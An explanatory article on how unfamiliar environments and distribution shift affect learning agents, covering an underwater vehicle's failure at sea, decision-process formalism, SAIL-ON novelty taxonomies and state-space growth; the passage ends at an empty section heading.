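# How unfamiliar environments enlarge the range of situations a learning agent must handle

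## What makes an environment unfamiliar to a learning agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Robots, game-playing programs, self-driving cars and software built on large language models can all be agents. A learning agent learns how to choose actions from experience, often in a simulator, and then has to work somewhere else. The new environment is unfamiliar to the extent that it differs from the one where the agent learned. For an agent steering a ship, an extra vessel in the harbour and a rudder that responds differently than before are both unfamiliar, but they cause different kinds of trouble.

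### An underwater vehicle leaves its simulator

Wilson, McMahon and Aha (2014) used a simulator to develop a motion and task-planning system for an autonomous underwater vehicle, a robot submarine that may go for hours without contact with its operators. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) recounts the problems the system then had at sea. In the simulator, perception matched the state of the world one to one, so a changed reading meant that something in the world had changed. At sea, noise and other environmental factors meant that many different readings could represent what was, for the planner's purposes, the same situation. The software kept finding discrepancies between its sensor readings and its model of the world, and each one could trigger another round of planning. A robot in that loop can freeze, drift off course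 or lose contact with its users. The vehicle could carry out effectively no nontrivial task until its designers changed the software.

The solution was to put the readings into bounding boxes, so that the planner dealt with a few coarse groups instead of every distinct value. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, describe the 2014 paper's technique, "bounded expectations", in terms of intervals. If the fuel level is between l and u, and a trip of distance d burns f(d), the level after the trip should be between l − f(d) and u − f(d). Only a reading outside that interval counts as a discrepancy. For example, if the level was between 60 and 64 and the trip burns 10, the agent accepts any reading from 50 to 54, so it can miss a small leak.

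The retelling may compress the history a little. In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) say that work on simulated vehicles inspired the 2014 paper, and they cite a 2018 paper for their tests in the water. The vehicle was also more a planner than a learner. But its designers had built into its reasoning the assumption that sensor readings match the world as neatly as they did in the simulator. Training builds such regularities into a learned system in much the same way, and the failure would look the same in both.

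### The parts of a decision problem

Describing exactly what the sea changed requires a few terms. The state is the true condition of the environment at a given moment. In Wilson and Aha's model, the state includes the vehicle's position, heading and speed, the position and velocity of other vessels and of mine-like objects on the seabed, and the outlines of the regions the vehicle must survey. The state space is the set of all states the environment can be in. An observation is the part of the state that the agent perceives, which here is whatever the sensors return. The reward is a number that scores what just happened, and it is higher when the vehicle surveys a larger region. The transition is the step from one state to the next after an action. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

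A Markov decision process puts these parts together. One common way to write it is as a tuple, which is just an ordered list:

(S, A, P, R, μ, γ)

S is the state space and A the set of actions. P gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R generates the reward, μ is the probability distribution over starting states, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and normally below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. "Markov" refers to an assumption about P: the present state and action determine the odds for the next state, and earlier history adds nothing. An ocean current that varies from hour to hour breaks the assumption unless the current is itself part of the state. (Wilson and Aha in fact plan over whole tasks, such as surveying a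 stretch of seabed, and keep costs like time and collision risk apart from reward, so the vehicle illustrates the formalism only loosely.)

In this basic form the agent sees the state itself. A partially observed Markov decision process drops that convenience and adds two items to the list:

(S, A, P, R, μ, γ, Ω, O)

Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives p(o | s), the probability of observation o when the true state is s. The agent must now act on observations, perhaps with some memory of earlier ones. In the simulator, each state produced a single, distinct observation, so the vehicle's software could treat o as if it were s without error. At sea, p(o | s) was spread over many values of o, and the same software treated each new value as a new state.

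### Where a shift can enter

An agent's training distribution consists of the situations it met in training and how often it met each. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one it meets in use, including a difference in frequency alone. For example, a vehicle that spent a tenth of its training in rough water and then spends most of its working life there has undergone a shift, even though it has been in rough water before.

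A definition this broad leaves open what caused the difference. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into five components and ask which of them changed. (Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error.) They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

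p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The first factor is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the previous transition. Four of the five components match items in the tuple, and the fifth belongs to the agent.

| Kind of shift | What it alters | A case for the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
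| Initial state | μ | Missions start in a crowded harbour instead of open water |
| Observation mechanism | O | Sonar returns become noisier |
| Transition dynamics | P | A current pushes the vehicle sideways under the same command |
| Reward mechanism | R | Operators now value an unnoticed survey over a fast one |
| Policy implementation | Nothing in the tuple; the executed policy changes | The onboard computer runs the policy at lower numerical precision |

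Any of these changes can fall between training and use, or arrive while the agent is already at work, or both.

Wibowo and colleagues use the term "distributional shift" only when one of the five components has changed. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees a different scene at every step, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start moving at random instead, the transition dynamics have changed. Wibowo and colleagues also exclude new states that an agent reaches only because learning has altered its policy. The broader usage includes these states, which matter because an agent can end up in unfamiliar situations even when its environment has not changed. The stricter usage separates causes from symptoms, which helps because several causes can produce the same odd readings or falling scores.

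An environment can change without changing how often an agent makes each observation. In one example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera, so the right side looks like the left. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, even though the starting probabilities and the camera have both changed and every observation is now wrong. Moving can reveal the error, because the picture then shifts in the wrong direction.

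Performance also depends heavily on which component of the environment shifts. Wibowo and colleagues rearranged published results for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. The policy learned without noise and scored 5,751. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901, a loss of 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation on its actions cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34%. They class action noise as a change in transitions because the agent's command stays the same and only its effect varies. These figures show that results for one component are a poor guide to results for another. They do not prove that observation shifts are worse in general, because noise with the same standard deviation may not disturb observations and actions equally.

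Comparisons between methods also show that robustness depends on the kind of change. On simulated robot-hand tasks, a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training conditions, 60% under a hard change of colours and 16% under a hard change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, succeeded about 89% of the time in training conditions, 32% under the colour change and 51% under the camera change. Yet none of the robustness studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for mapping tested a change in the observation mechanism, the kind of change that stalled the underwater vehicle.

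### Three senses of "more situations"

People often say that the real world confronts an agent with more situations than its training did. The phrase covers three different things.

In the simplest case, the extra situations are states that were always possible but that the agent never reached in training. The state space itself does not change. For example, a driving policy trained on highways may then meet roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels, provided the description of the state can already express those layouts. Wibowo and colleagues class that case as an initial-state shift. The agent can also reach unfamiliar states through a series of its own slightly wrong actions. In principle, more training in the right places would give it the experience it lacks.

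New variables or new entities enlarge the state space itself. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, give the example of a chessboard that gains extra columns. An agent that had practiced only on the ordinary board would never have seen a piece on the new squares. For the underwater vehicle, one more vessel adds four numbers on a flat chart, two for position and two for velocity, and each setting of those numbers can occur alongside every state that existed before. When there are many outside entities, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, warn of a "combinatorial explosion" in the states needed to capture their interactions. A policy that takes a fixed list of inputs may also have no place for a new entity, and will then act as though it were not there.

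In the third case, the states are the same as before, but actions have different effects in them. Holder and colleagues give the example of a chess rule under which capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own. The board looks the same, but a move the agent learned was good is now a blunder. In two physical examples from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a vehicle executes a move but stays where it is, either because it is stuck in mud or because part of its machinery has failed. Only P has changed in the tuple. The agent has plenty of experience of such states, but that experience misleads it, which is arguably worse than having none. A check for unusual observations detects nothing until the agent acts and gets an unexpected result.

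The boundaries between these cases depend on how the state is described. Mud is a state that training neglected if the condition of the ground is one of the variables, but otherwise it appears as a change in what the "move" command does. Wilson and Aha let the list of vessels and other points of interest grow and shrink during a mission, so their state space already allows for a new arrival. In a model with exactly one slot for another ship, a second ship would enlarge the space. Classifying a change therefore requires a fixed description, normally the one the designers gave the agent. That choice is not entirely arbitrary, since the agent has to work with the same description.

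The vehicle met more than one kind of unfamiliarity at sea. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues say that the real environment had more dimensions than the simulated one, which is an enlarged state space. They also say that a greater diversity of readings could represent a single state, which added observations but no states. Bounding boxes suited this second problem well, because grouping the readings restored something close to the one-to-one match the planner had relied on. They could not have supplied a variable that the planner's model lacked. A change of reward falls outside all three senses of unfamiliarity, because it changes what counts as success but not the states or the effects of actions.

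Holder and colleagues use the phrase "open-world AI" only where an agent faces sudden, unannounced changes that degrade its performance because they violate its designers' assumptions or lie outside its training data. A change that breaks an assumption built or trained into the agent is called a novelty, and several research groups have proposed formal theories of novelty. All three senses of "more situations" can involve a novelty. For example, the sea broke the assumption that a changed reading means a changed world, and the altered capture rule breaks the assumption that taking a piece is good.

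### Accident and opponent

The tuple does not record why a component changed. Silt in the water and a deliberate jammer can degrade the same sonar by the same amount, and p(o | s) will be identical in the two cases. Silt occurs regardless of what the vehicle's software handles badly, but an opponent can study those weak points and choose the change that exploits them. A contested environment is one in which an opponent alters conditions to make the agent fail.

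An opponent may be able to make an environment unfamiliar without changing the rules. Holder and colleagues cite cyclic attacks on programs that play the board game Go, in which an adversary beats a strong learned player with a pattern of play that the player has little experience of. The resulting positions were always legal, so this is the first sense of "more situations", except that the adversary deliberately steers the agent towards them. The opponent's replies are also part of the agent's environment, and an unfamiliar reply changes which position follows a given move, so the attack partly fits the third sense too.

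At sea, the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart as they happen. In at-sea tests by Wilson, McMahon and colleagues, the vehicle unexpectedly met a possibly hostile vessel. Wilson and Aha list what the software must consider when another vessel intrudes on a survey: whether there is a risk of collision, whether to refine its estimate of the vessel's position and velocity, whether to find out what type of vessel it is, and how much extra risk manoeuvring to do so would add. A fishing boat and a pursuer may be represented in the state by the same four numbers, even though only the pursuer's next move depends on what the vehicle does.

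## How can the ways an environment may change be described?

Designers learn little about a change from knowing only which part of the decision problem it affects. A strong current, a jammed rudder and a propeller fouled with kelp all alter an underwater vehicle's transition dynamics, but preparing the vehicle for the current does not prepare it for the kelp. Building tests, or comparing how two agents did on them, requires a more detailed description of the change. Much of the work on such descriptions came out of SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023.

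### Describing the world before the change

Describing how an environment changes first requires a way to describe the environment itself. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) lists four things that such a description must cover.

The setting is the space where everything happens, including how many dimensions it has, how far it extends, and which properties, such as salinity or wind, vary from place to place. Structures are the things in that space and the categories they belong to. Langley also counts the contents of agents' minds as structures, including beliefs about who is an enemy. Processes change structures over time. Some are physical, like falling, while others are the effects of an agent's actions or turn objects into perceptions. Constraints cover both the laws of nature and the goals and social norms that guide other agents.

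A change to an environment alters its setting, structures, processes, or constraints. Langley gives the example of a vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a different region. Stronger currents alter the setting, and an unfamiliar kelp adds a category to the structures. Near a volcanic vent, new chemical reactions that degrade the batteries add a process. If those reactions could later start at a lower temperature, a constraint would have changed.

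Langley's list is informal and has no notation, which Langley said a full theory would need. It is still specific enough that Langley could draw hypotheses from it for others to test. One is that agents will recover more easily from changed structures than from changed processes. Another is that a change everywhere at once, such as thicker water across a whole ocean, will hurt performance more than a local change, but agents will recover from it faster because it gives them more evidence to learn from.

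### New in the world, in the observations or to the agent

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) provides tests for whether a situation is new, rather than a list of changes. The tests apply in three spaces: world space (the states), observation space (the observations) and agent space (the agent's internal states). A perceptual operator, which corresponds to O in the tuple, turns each world state into an observation.

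The tests for the world and for observations use a dissimilarity function, D. It takes two states and returns a number, zero or higher, for how much they differ as far as the task is concerned. Let E be the record of every world state the agent has been through. A state w′ is a world novelty if even its closest match in that record is too far away:

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, over all w in E

The threshold δ_w depends on the task and on what its users need. The test for observation novelty has the same form, but it has its own threshold and its function D_o converts both states into observations before comparing them. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state reserved for unknown things. If the agent confidently mistakes a new object for a familiar one, no agent novelty occurs.

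E is a record of what happened to the agent, whether or not the agent remembers it. So only an all-knowing observer, which Boult and colleagues call an oracle, can say whether the world is truly new.

Either the world state or the observation can be new without the other being new. The underwater vehicle's noisy readings are an example of what Boult and colleagues call faux novelty, a new observation of an old world state. The label fits only if the noise does not count as part of the world state. An imperceptible novelty is a new world state that produces no new observation.

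A difference may not do any harm, so the framework measures harm separately as regret, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action. Boult and colleagues tried both measures on cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The loss is 1 if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre, and 0 otherwise. The agent's regret is 1 − 0 = 1 if it pushes left and drops the pole when a push to the right would have saved it, but 1 − 1 = 0 if the pole would have fallen either way. Because regret counts only avoidable losses, it can be zero even when the agent scores very badly, if the change defeats every possible policy.

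To measure dissimilarity, they took an agent that acts optimally in the old world and ran it in the new one. At each step they compared the observation its action produced under the new physics with the one it would have produced under the old physics, then averaged the squared differences over the run. Two runs under the same physics score zero even if the pole starts at different angles, whereas a plain distance between states would have made the runs look as if they came from different worlds.

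When Boult and colleagues changed the strength of the agent's push, its predictions became wrong, and the error grew with the size of the change. Yet within reasonable limits, the agent kept the pole up just as well as before, without ever correcting its model of the world. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the length of the pole were also harmless. The term for such cases is managed novelty. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt the agent's performance, because it changes which way the agent should push. Once that force exceeded the agent's own push, no policy could keep the pole up.

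World regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows everything, while observation regret compares it with the best that any agent could do with the same observations. A novelty is called a nuisance novelty when these two measures differ significantly. To extend an example from the paper, suppose an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. An oracle would move the cart in time, so world regret is high. The agent's sensors can't detect the pendulum, so no agent with those sensors could have done better, and observation regret is close to zero. Boult and colleagues say that evaluations should avoid such cases or at least allow for them. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the agent lacked a sensor.

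### The eight types agreed in SAIL-ON

In SAIL-ON, several teams built tests at the same time, in games and simulators that had little in common. DARPA's original call for proposals defined novelty in terms of broken assumptions, and Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, call this a good definition that covers a very broad space. The programme divided that space into types of novelty, nine in an early version and eight in the final one. Holder and colleagues illustrate each of the eight with a change to chess.

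| Type | What is new | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing with no will of its own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Another agent, or a feature of one | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How another agent behaves | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | A fixed relationship between several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
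| Interactions | A behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment (earlier "rules") | Something general that belongs to no particular thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | A series of changes that no agent directly chose | Captured pieces return after a delay |

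Some of the placements are debatable. For example, a new opening strategy is surely also a new way of behaving, which would make it an "actions" novelty.

The programme called this list a hierarchy and numbered its levels from 1 to 8, but the levels are not ranked by difficulty. Doctor and colleagues explain that SAIL-ON's teams graded difficulty separately, with easy, medium and hard versions based on how hard it is to adapt to the change.

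Changes of the same type can have very different effects, as an example from Kejriwal and Thomas shows. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only blue properties. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each becomes its own colour group, and whoever buys either can start building at once. A good player would change strategy immediately. If both turn lime green, an agent can play as before, provided its software can handle the new colour name. Both changes give an object a new attribute, so they belong to the same type.

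How hard a novelty is to detect varies in the same way. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) describes a test on human players of Angry Birds, a game about shooting birds from a slingshot. For each type of novelty, the researchers generated 100 levels, calculated how hard the novelty would be to notice in each, and sorted the levels into easy, medium and hard. Players detected the novelty least often in the hard levels. Holder and colleagues conclude more generally that a task's difficulty depends heavily on the agent and that there is no clear way to measure it in advance.

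The types are more useful for checking how much a set of tests covers. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) designed one Angry Birds novelty for each of the eight types and applied each novelty to five physical situations, such as rolling, falling and sliding. With the resulting grid of 40 kinds of task, researchers can see whether an agent fails with one novelty in every situation or in one situation whatever the novelty, patterns that a haphazard collection of tests could easily miss.

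The eight types do not distinguish predictable changes from unpredictable ones. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI benchmarks, treats predictability separately. Its coders note any change, predictable or not, in requirements, roles, resources or conditions while the work is under way, and then record whether it was predictable.

### Changing the dynamics or changing the scenarios

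SAIL-ON defined its types of novelty in ordinary language, and different groups built novelties to different standards. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, tried to remove this ambiguity by describing environments in a formal language. A change is then a sequence of edits to the description.

An environment in this framework has two parts. The domain holds the dynamics: what kinds of thing can exist, what each action does, and what happens when no one acts. The scenario generator draws a starting state from a probability distribution and contains the formula for scoring performance. R-transformations edit the domain, so they can change S, A or P in the tuple. T-transformations edit the scenario generator, so they change μ or the reward. Both letters come from an older theory of creativity,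 and the R does not stand for reward.

Their version of cart-pole can include several carts and moving blocks. For an R-transformation, they give each agent a limited budget for pushing. One edit subtracts the force of each push from the budget, and another allows a push only while the budget is larger than the force. With a budget of 100 and a force of 1, the agent gets 99 pushes. If a policy learned to keep the pole up with constant small corrections, its pushes will then stop working, even in familiar states.

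One example of a T-transformation doubles the blocks' initial velocity, from 1 to 2 in either direction. This changes only the starting conditions, and the laws of motion stay the same.

The push budget involves both kinds of transformation. The new rules about pushing are R-transformations, but setting the initial figure of 100 is a T-transformation, because that figure has to come from the scenario generator. Realistic changes will often combine the two.

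Molineaux and colleagues also wrote a formal test for each of the eight types. For a goal novelty, some edit must replace the scoring formula. An object novelty must add a new kind of object, a new property or a new starting distribution, and the addition must be able to affect what happens or how the agent scores, which excludes purely decorative changes.

They admit that the same change can fall into a different type if someone describes the original environment differently, and that an agent that has learned its own description of the world may not divide it up as a human would. They also admit that the formal language cannot describe what an agent is able to observe, so it cannot express a robot losing its GPS signal. This gap is serious because the noise that stalled the underwater vehicle was a change in observation.

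### New to an agent, or a difference between two environments?

Boult and colleagues treat novelty as relative to what a given agent has experienced up to a given time. Molineaux and colleagues treat it as the difference between two environments, which exists whether or not any agent encounters it.

Suppose two laboratories each test an agent on the doubled block velocities, and only one agent trained with fast blocks. On the agent-relative view, the test is a novelty only for the other agent. Molineaux and colleagues object that this view never lets researchers truly compare two agents on the "same" novelty unless the agents have identical histories. If a novelty is instead defined as a written edit, both laboratories can run the same test and repeat it years later, and a program can generate new edits at random.

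However, knowing the edit is not enough to predict whether it will matter to a given agent. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, point out that the height of a lamp is a new concept to a robot vacuum cleaner but irrelevant to cleaning a floor. Flipping a room's layout is a novelty for an agent that has memorized it, but perhaps not for one that steers by measuring distances to its surroundings. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) also treats novelty as specific to the agent, because each agent has only partial knowledge of the world. Even Molineaux and colleagues accept that agent-relative definitions can identify how prepared an agent is for new challenges, which presumably matters to someone about to deploy it.

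Goel and colleagues combine the two views. Their software changes a simulated world's layout, objects, crafting recipes, available actions, dynamics or costs, and they call a change a novelty only for agents to which it is new. To keep comparisons fair, they want to measure each agent against others of similar ability that have no special mechanisms for handling novelty. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) ties changes more closely to the agent by deriving each one from an assumption that a successful run relied on.

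It seems right to define the test by an edit and then use an agent-relative measure, such as regret, to record how the test affected each agent. The rival definitions therefore seem to conflict less than they first appear to. Anyone reporting an average still has to choose which changes to include. A fixed set of edits gives every agent the same test but includes changes that were harmless to some of them, while counting only the changes that harmed that agent's performance gives each agent a different test.

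### Scenario Zero

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies the eight types to a simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range grows, the missiles shoot the jet down before it reaches the store. The agent does not recognize the change and keeps sending more aircraft, which the enemy also destroys.

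The launchers have goals, so they count as agents, and their longer range is an "agents" novelty. Chadwick and colleagues suggest other variants for every type:

| Type | Variant of Scenario Zero |
|---|---|
| Objects | There is a town or embassy nearby that must not come under fire |
| Agents | A launcher's missiles reach farther, or there are more launchers |
| Actions | A launcher becomes mobile, or turns out to be a decoy |
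| Relations | A launcher is on more difficult terrain, or a sensor breaks and sends no data |
| Interactions | A mobile launcher moves towards the jet, or a sensor sends false data |
| Environment (here "rules") | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| Goals | A launcher's task is now to destroy the jet instead of defending the store |
| Events | An enemy fighter jet appears in the middle of the mission |

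A sensor that gives no readings and one that gives false readings are in different rows here, although both change the observation mechanism in the tuple. An enemy fighter also looks more like an agent than an event. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some novelties could go in more than one row, and put each where it fits best.

They then grade the longer range by difficulty. In each grade, the simulator can draw the range from a normal distribution. The mean is 50 km with a standard deviation of 2 km for the easy version, 55 km with 2.5 km for the medium version, and 60 km with 3 km for the hard version. The team began testing with fixed ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km and planned to move to distributions later for greater realism.

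The bell curves overlap, so if the draws are independent, a medium range will exceed a hard one about 10% of the time, and an easy range will exceed a medium one about 6% of the time. Other SAIL-ON teams often used uniform distributions, which have strict limits, to avoid this overlap.

A larger problem is that the grades measure the size of the edit, while the damage depends on the agent's policy. Suppose the jet's usual route passes 52 km from a launcher and a missile always hits a jet within range. The missile's range would then be long enough to reach the jet in 16% of easy draws, 88% of medium draws and more than 99% of hard draws, so medium and hard are almost the same test for that route. For a route that never comes within 75 km of a launcher, all three grades are practically harmless.

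If an agent's model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km and the agent meets one that flies 51 km, Chadwick and colleagues say that the change is technically novel but would probably not affect the agent, and might be a "nuisance novelty". They cite Boult and colleagues for the term but use it more loosely. Under Boult and colleagues' stricter definition, the 51 km range is not a novelty if the difference falls below the threshold δ_w, and it is a managed novelty if the difference exceeds the threshold but does no harm. It would be a nuisance novelty if the extra kilometre got the jet shot down and the agent could not have detected the danger from its observations. In that case, an oracle would have flown around the launcher, but even the best agent with the same sensors would have flown the route the jet took.

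### Changes nobody has thought of

These schemes can sort a change once somebody has thought of it, but they cannot list every change that might occur. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that works by generating novelties "must be incomplete". Once its designers have fixed the possible states and the transformations between them, they have fixed everything the theory can produce, so its world is closed by definition. Molineaux and colleagues can generate infinitely many novelties, but an infinite set can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out 7. For example, no sequence of their edits removes a robot's GPS signal.

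A test for novelty does not need such a list. Boult and colleagues compare their approach to an equation for a shape, which determines whether a point lies on the shape without a procedure for drawing it. But people still have to choose the variables that make up world space, and the dissimilarity function cannot detect a change in a variable they left out. Boult and colleagues also note that the real world may change in ways that break even the oracle's assumptions.

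Chadwick and colleagues give an example from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. The Serbian forces relied heavily on surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns, so allied aircraft had to fly higher than planned and targets were harder to find. The Serbian forces also unexpectedly used missiles with radar emission control. An analyst today can classify that tactic under "actions", but having the category in 1999 would not have led anyone to expect it.

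Holder and colleagues concede that, even in simulation, "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered". To address this, SAIL-ON kept its evaluators apart from the teams designing the agents. Each change was meant to surprise both an agent and its designers, but the evaluators had still thought of every change themselves.

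## How many situations does a new environment add?

Even when designers know every way an environment can vary, there are soon too many combinations for an agent to train on them all. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather-related factors that can affect a military vehicle: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud cover, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. If each factor has four settings, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Adding an eleventh factor with four settings, such as the type of ground, raises the total to 4,194,304. At one test a minute without stopping, testing every combination would take about two years with ten factors and eight years with eleven.

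### Why states multiply

Every value of a new variable can occur with every combination of the old ones, so n variables with k values each give k^n states. Dividing an existing variable more finely adds far fewer states than adding a new one. A fifth value for one of the ten weather factors raises the total by a quarter, to 1,310,720, while an eleventh factor quadruples the original total. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, with each variable counting as one dimension.

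The same amount of training therefore covers a smaller share of the state space with each added factor. Suppose an agent trains on a million situations, drawn at random with every combination equally likely. It will meet about 61% of the combinations of ten factors, but only about 21% of the combinations of eleven. If the eleventh factor never varied in training, because all the training took place on tarmac, the agent will have met about 15% of the eleven-factor combinations.

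These totals are upper limits, because many combinations cannot occur, such as snow falling at 30 °C. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold an X or an O, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 boards, but the rule that players take turns leaves only 6,045 boards with at least one mark. Some of those are impossible too, since play stops when someone wins. A learning agent also doesn't need to visit every state. If it handles fog and heavy rain in the same way because both reduce how far it can see, experience of one may prepare it for the other.

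### Size, sparsity and diversity

Doctor and colleagues use "complexity" for the space of possibilities and "difficulty" for the challenge a specific novelty poses within it. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills. They then propose three kinds of measure, each with one question about the intrinsic part and one about the extrinsic part.

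| Measure | Intrinsic question | Extrinsic question |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | How big is the space of possible states? | How many decisions does success take? |
| Sparsity | How thinly is the useful information spread? | What share of attempts succeed? |
| Diversity | How hard is the information to summarize? | How hard is it to tell good choices from bad? |

Dimensionality is normally the base-10 logarithm of the number of possibilities, so a domain with a million states has a dimensionality of 6. For sequences of decisions, that number is b^d, where b is the number of options at each step and d is the number of steps. Sparsity can be the fraction of action sequences that succeed, so a low value means success is rare.

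They mostly measure diversity with Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility. Four equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 2 bits. If one kind occurs 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, because a forecaster who always predicts the common kind is rarely wrong.

They interpret entropy inconsistently. They state that diversity is greatest when entropy is about half its maximum, so they call a set of colour photographs with an entropy of 0.925 of the maximum undiverse. But they treat near-maximum entropy in Monopoly as a sign of high complexity. The three measures are better treated as a checklist than as a settled scale.

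### Adding a dimension and a ball

The cart-pole task shows how quickly the number of situations can grow. In the standard version, the cart moves along a line. In a three-dimensional version, the cart moves across a floor, the pole can lean in any direction, and balls fly around the space. Doctor and colleagues divide every position and angle into 100 values and every velocity into 10.

| Part of the state | Two dimensions | Three dimensions, one ball |
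|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 100 | 100² |
| Cart velocity | 10 | 10² |
| Pole angle | 100 | 100³ |
| Pole angular velocity | 10 | 10³ |
| Ball position | none | 100³ |
| Ball velocity | none | 10³ |
| Total states | 10^6 | 10^24 |

The total grows by a factor of 10^18. The extra freedom of the cart and pole, which have 10^15 states by themselves, contributes a factor of 10^9, and the ball contributes another 10^9. A second ball would multiply the total by 10^9 again, to 10^33.

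An agent facing novelty may also meet different versions of the world, such as ones with heavier carts or stronger gravity. Doctor and colleagues multiply the number of possible worlds by the number of starting states and call the base-10 logarithm of the product "game-space complexity". In two dimensions, eight properties of the world take ten values each, which makes 10^8 worlds. With 10^6 starting states, the product is 10^14 and the complexity is 14.

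For three dimensions, the paper gives a score of 27, but the same method yields about 35. Ten properties with ten values each, and five possible numbers of balls (from none to four), make 5 × 10^10 worlds, but the paper gives 4 × 10^10. The larger error is that the paper multiplies by 4 × 10^16 starting states instead of its own count of 10^24. The corrected product is 5 × 10^34, about 30 million times the printed one.

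Even 35 is too low for the worlds described, because it is based on exactly one ball per world. A world with four balls has 10^15 × (10^9)^4 = 10^51 states. There are 10^10 such worlds, so the total is about 10^61 if the balls count as distinct. Nearly all possible situations are in the worlds with the most balls, and an agent that trained with one ball would have seen none of them.

### More states or a harder task?

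Raising gravity in the two-dimensional version from 9.8 to 250 m/s² adds no states, since the cart can still be in the same 100 places and the pole at the same 100 angles. It changes only the transition dynamics. A small tilt grows about five times as fast, because the rate depends on the square root of gravity, so an agent has less time to correct it. Doctor and colleagues report that the change roughly halved the average performance of an agent based on a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the return from each possible action.

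The other intrinsic measures also changed little. The estimated fraction of successful action sequences fell from 0.117 to 0.112, compared with 0.054 for the three-dimensional version. Entropy, summed over everything the agent observes, fell from 20.6 to 17.6 bits, so the harder task is slightly simpler by that measure. The three-dimensional version had an entropy of 100 bits.

They also trained about 1,400 agents on each version for a fixed time and calculated the Gini index of the scores, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. It was 0.092 under normal gravity, 0.097 under strong gravity and 0.026 in three dimensions. But a low Gini index means only that the agents scored alike, whether well or badly, so it seems a poor substitute for the share of attempts that succeed.

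An extrinsic measure did detect the effect of gravity. Doctor and colleagues looked for the fewest network layers an agent needed to keep the pole up for 100 or 200 seconds when gravity differed from its training value. Agents needed more layers to reach 200 seconds than 100, especially when gravity had increased. Such a measure describes only one family of agents, and the ranking of the same changes might differ with another learning method.

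A huge state space can also contain an easy task. Doctor and colleagues imagine an agent that has to chop down one tree in a forest of a million, in a version of the game Minecraft. The number of possible forests is astronomical, but the agent can walk to the nearest tree and hit it. Adding an object can make a task easier, as when a boulder in a maze blocks a wrong turning.

Sparsity has a similar problem. In another of their examples, the tree is 12 steps away and the agent has 43 possible actions at each of 13 steps. Only 792 of the 43^13 possible sequences succeed, a fraction of about 5 × 10^−19. That fraction matters for an agent that acts at random, but it matters little for one that can see the tree and knows how to walk towards it.

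Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average, though their own examples seem to rule out "always". A count of situations is still useful as a warning about how much of a new environment training has left out, but it should not be used to predict the agent's score.

### The counts depend on the ruler

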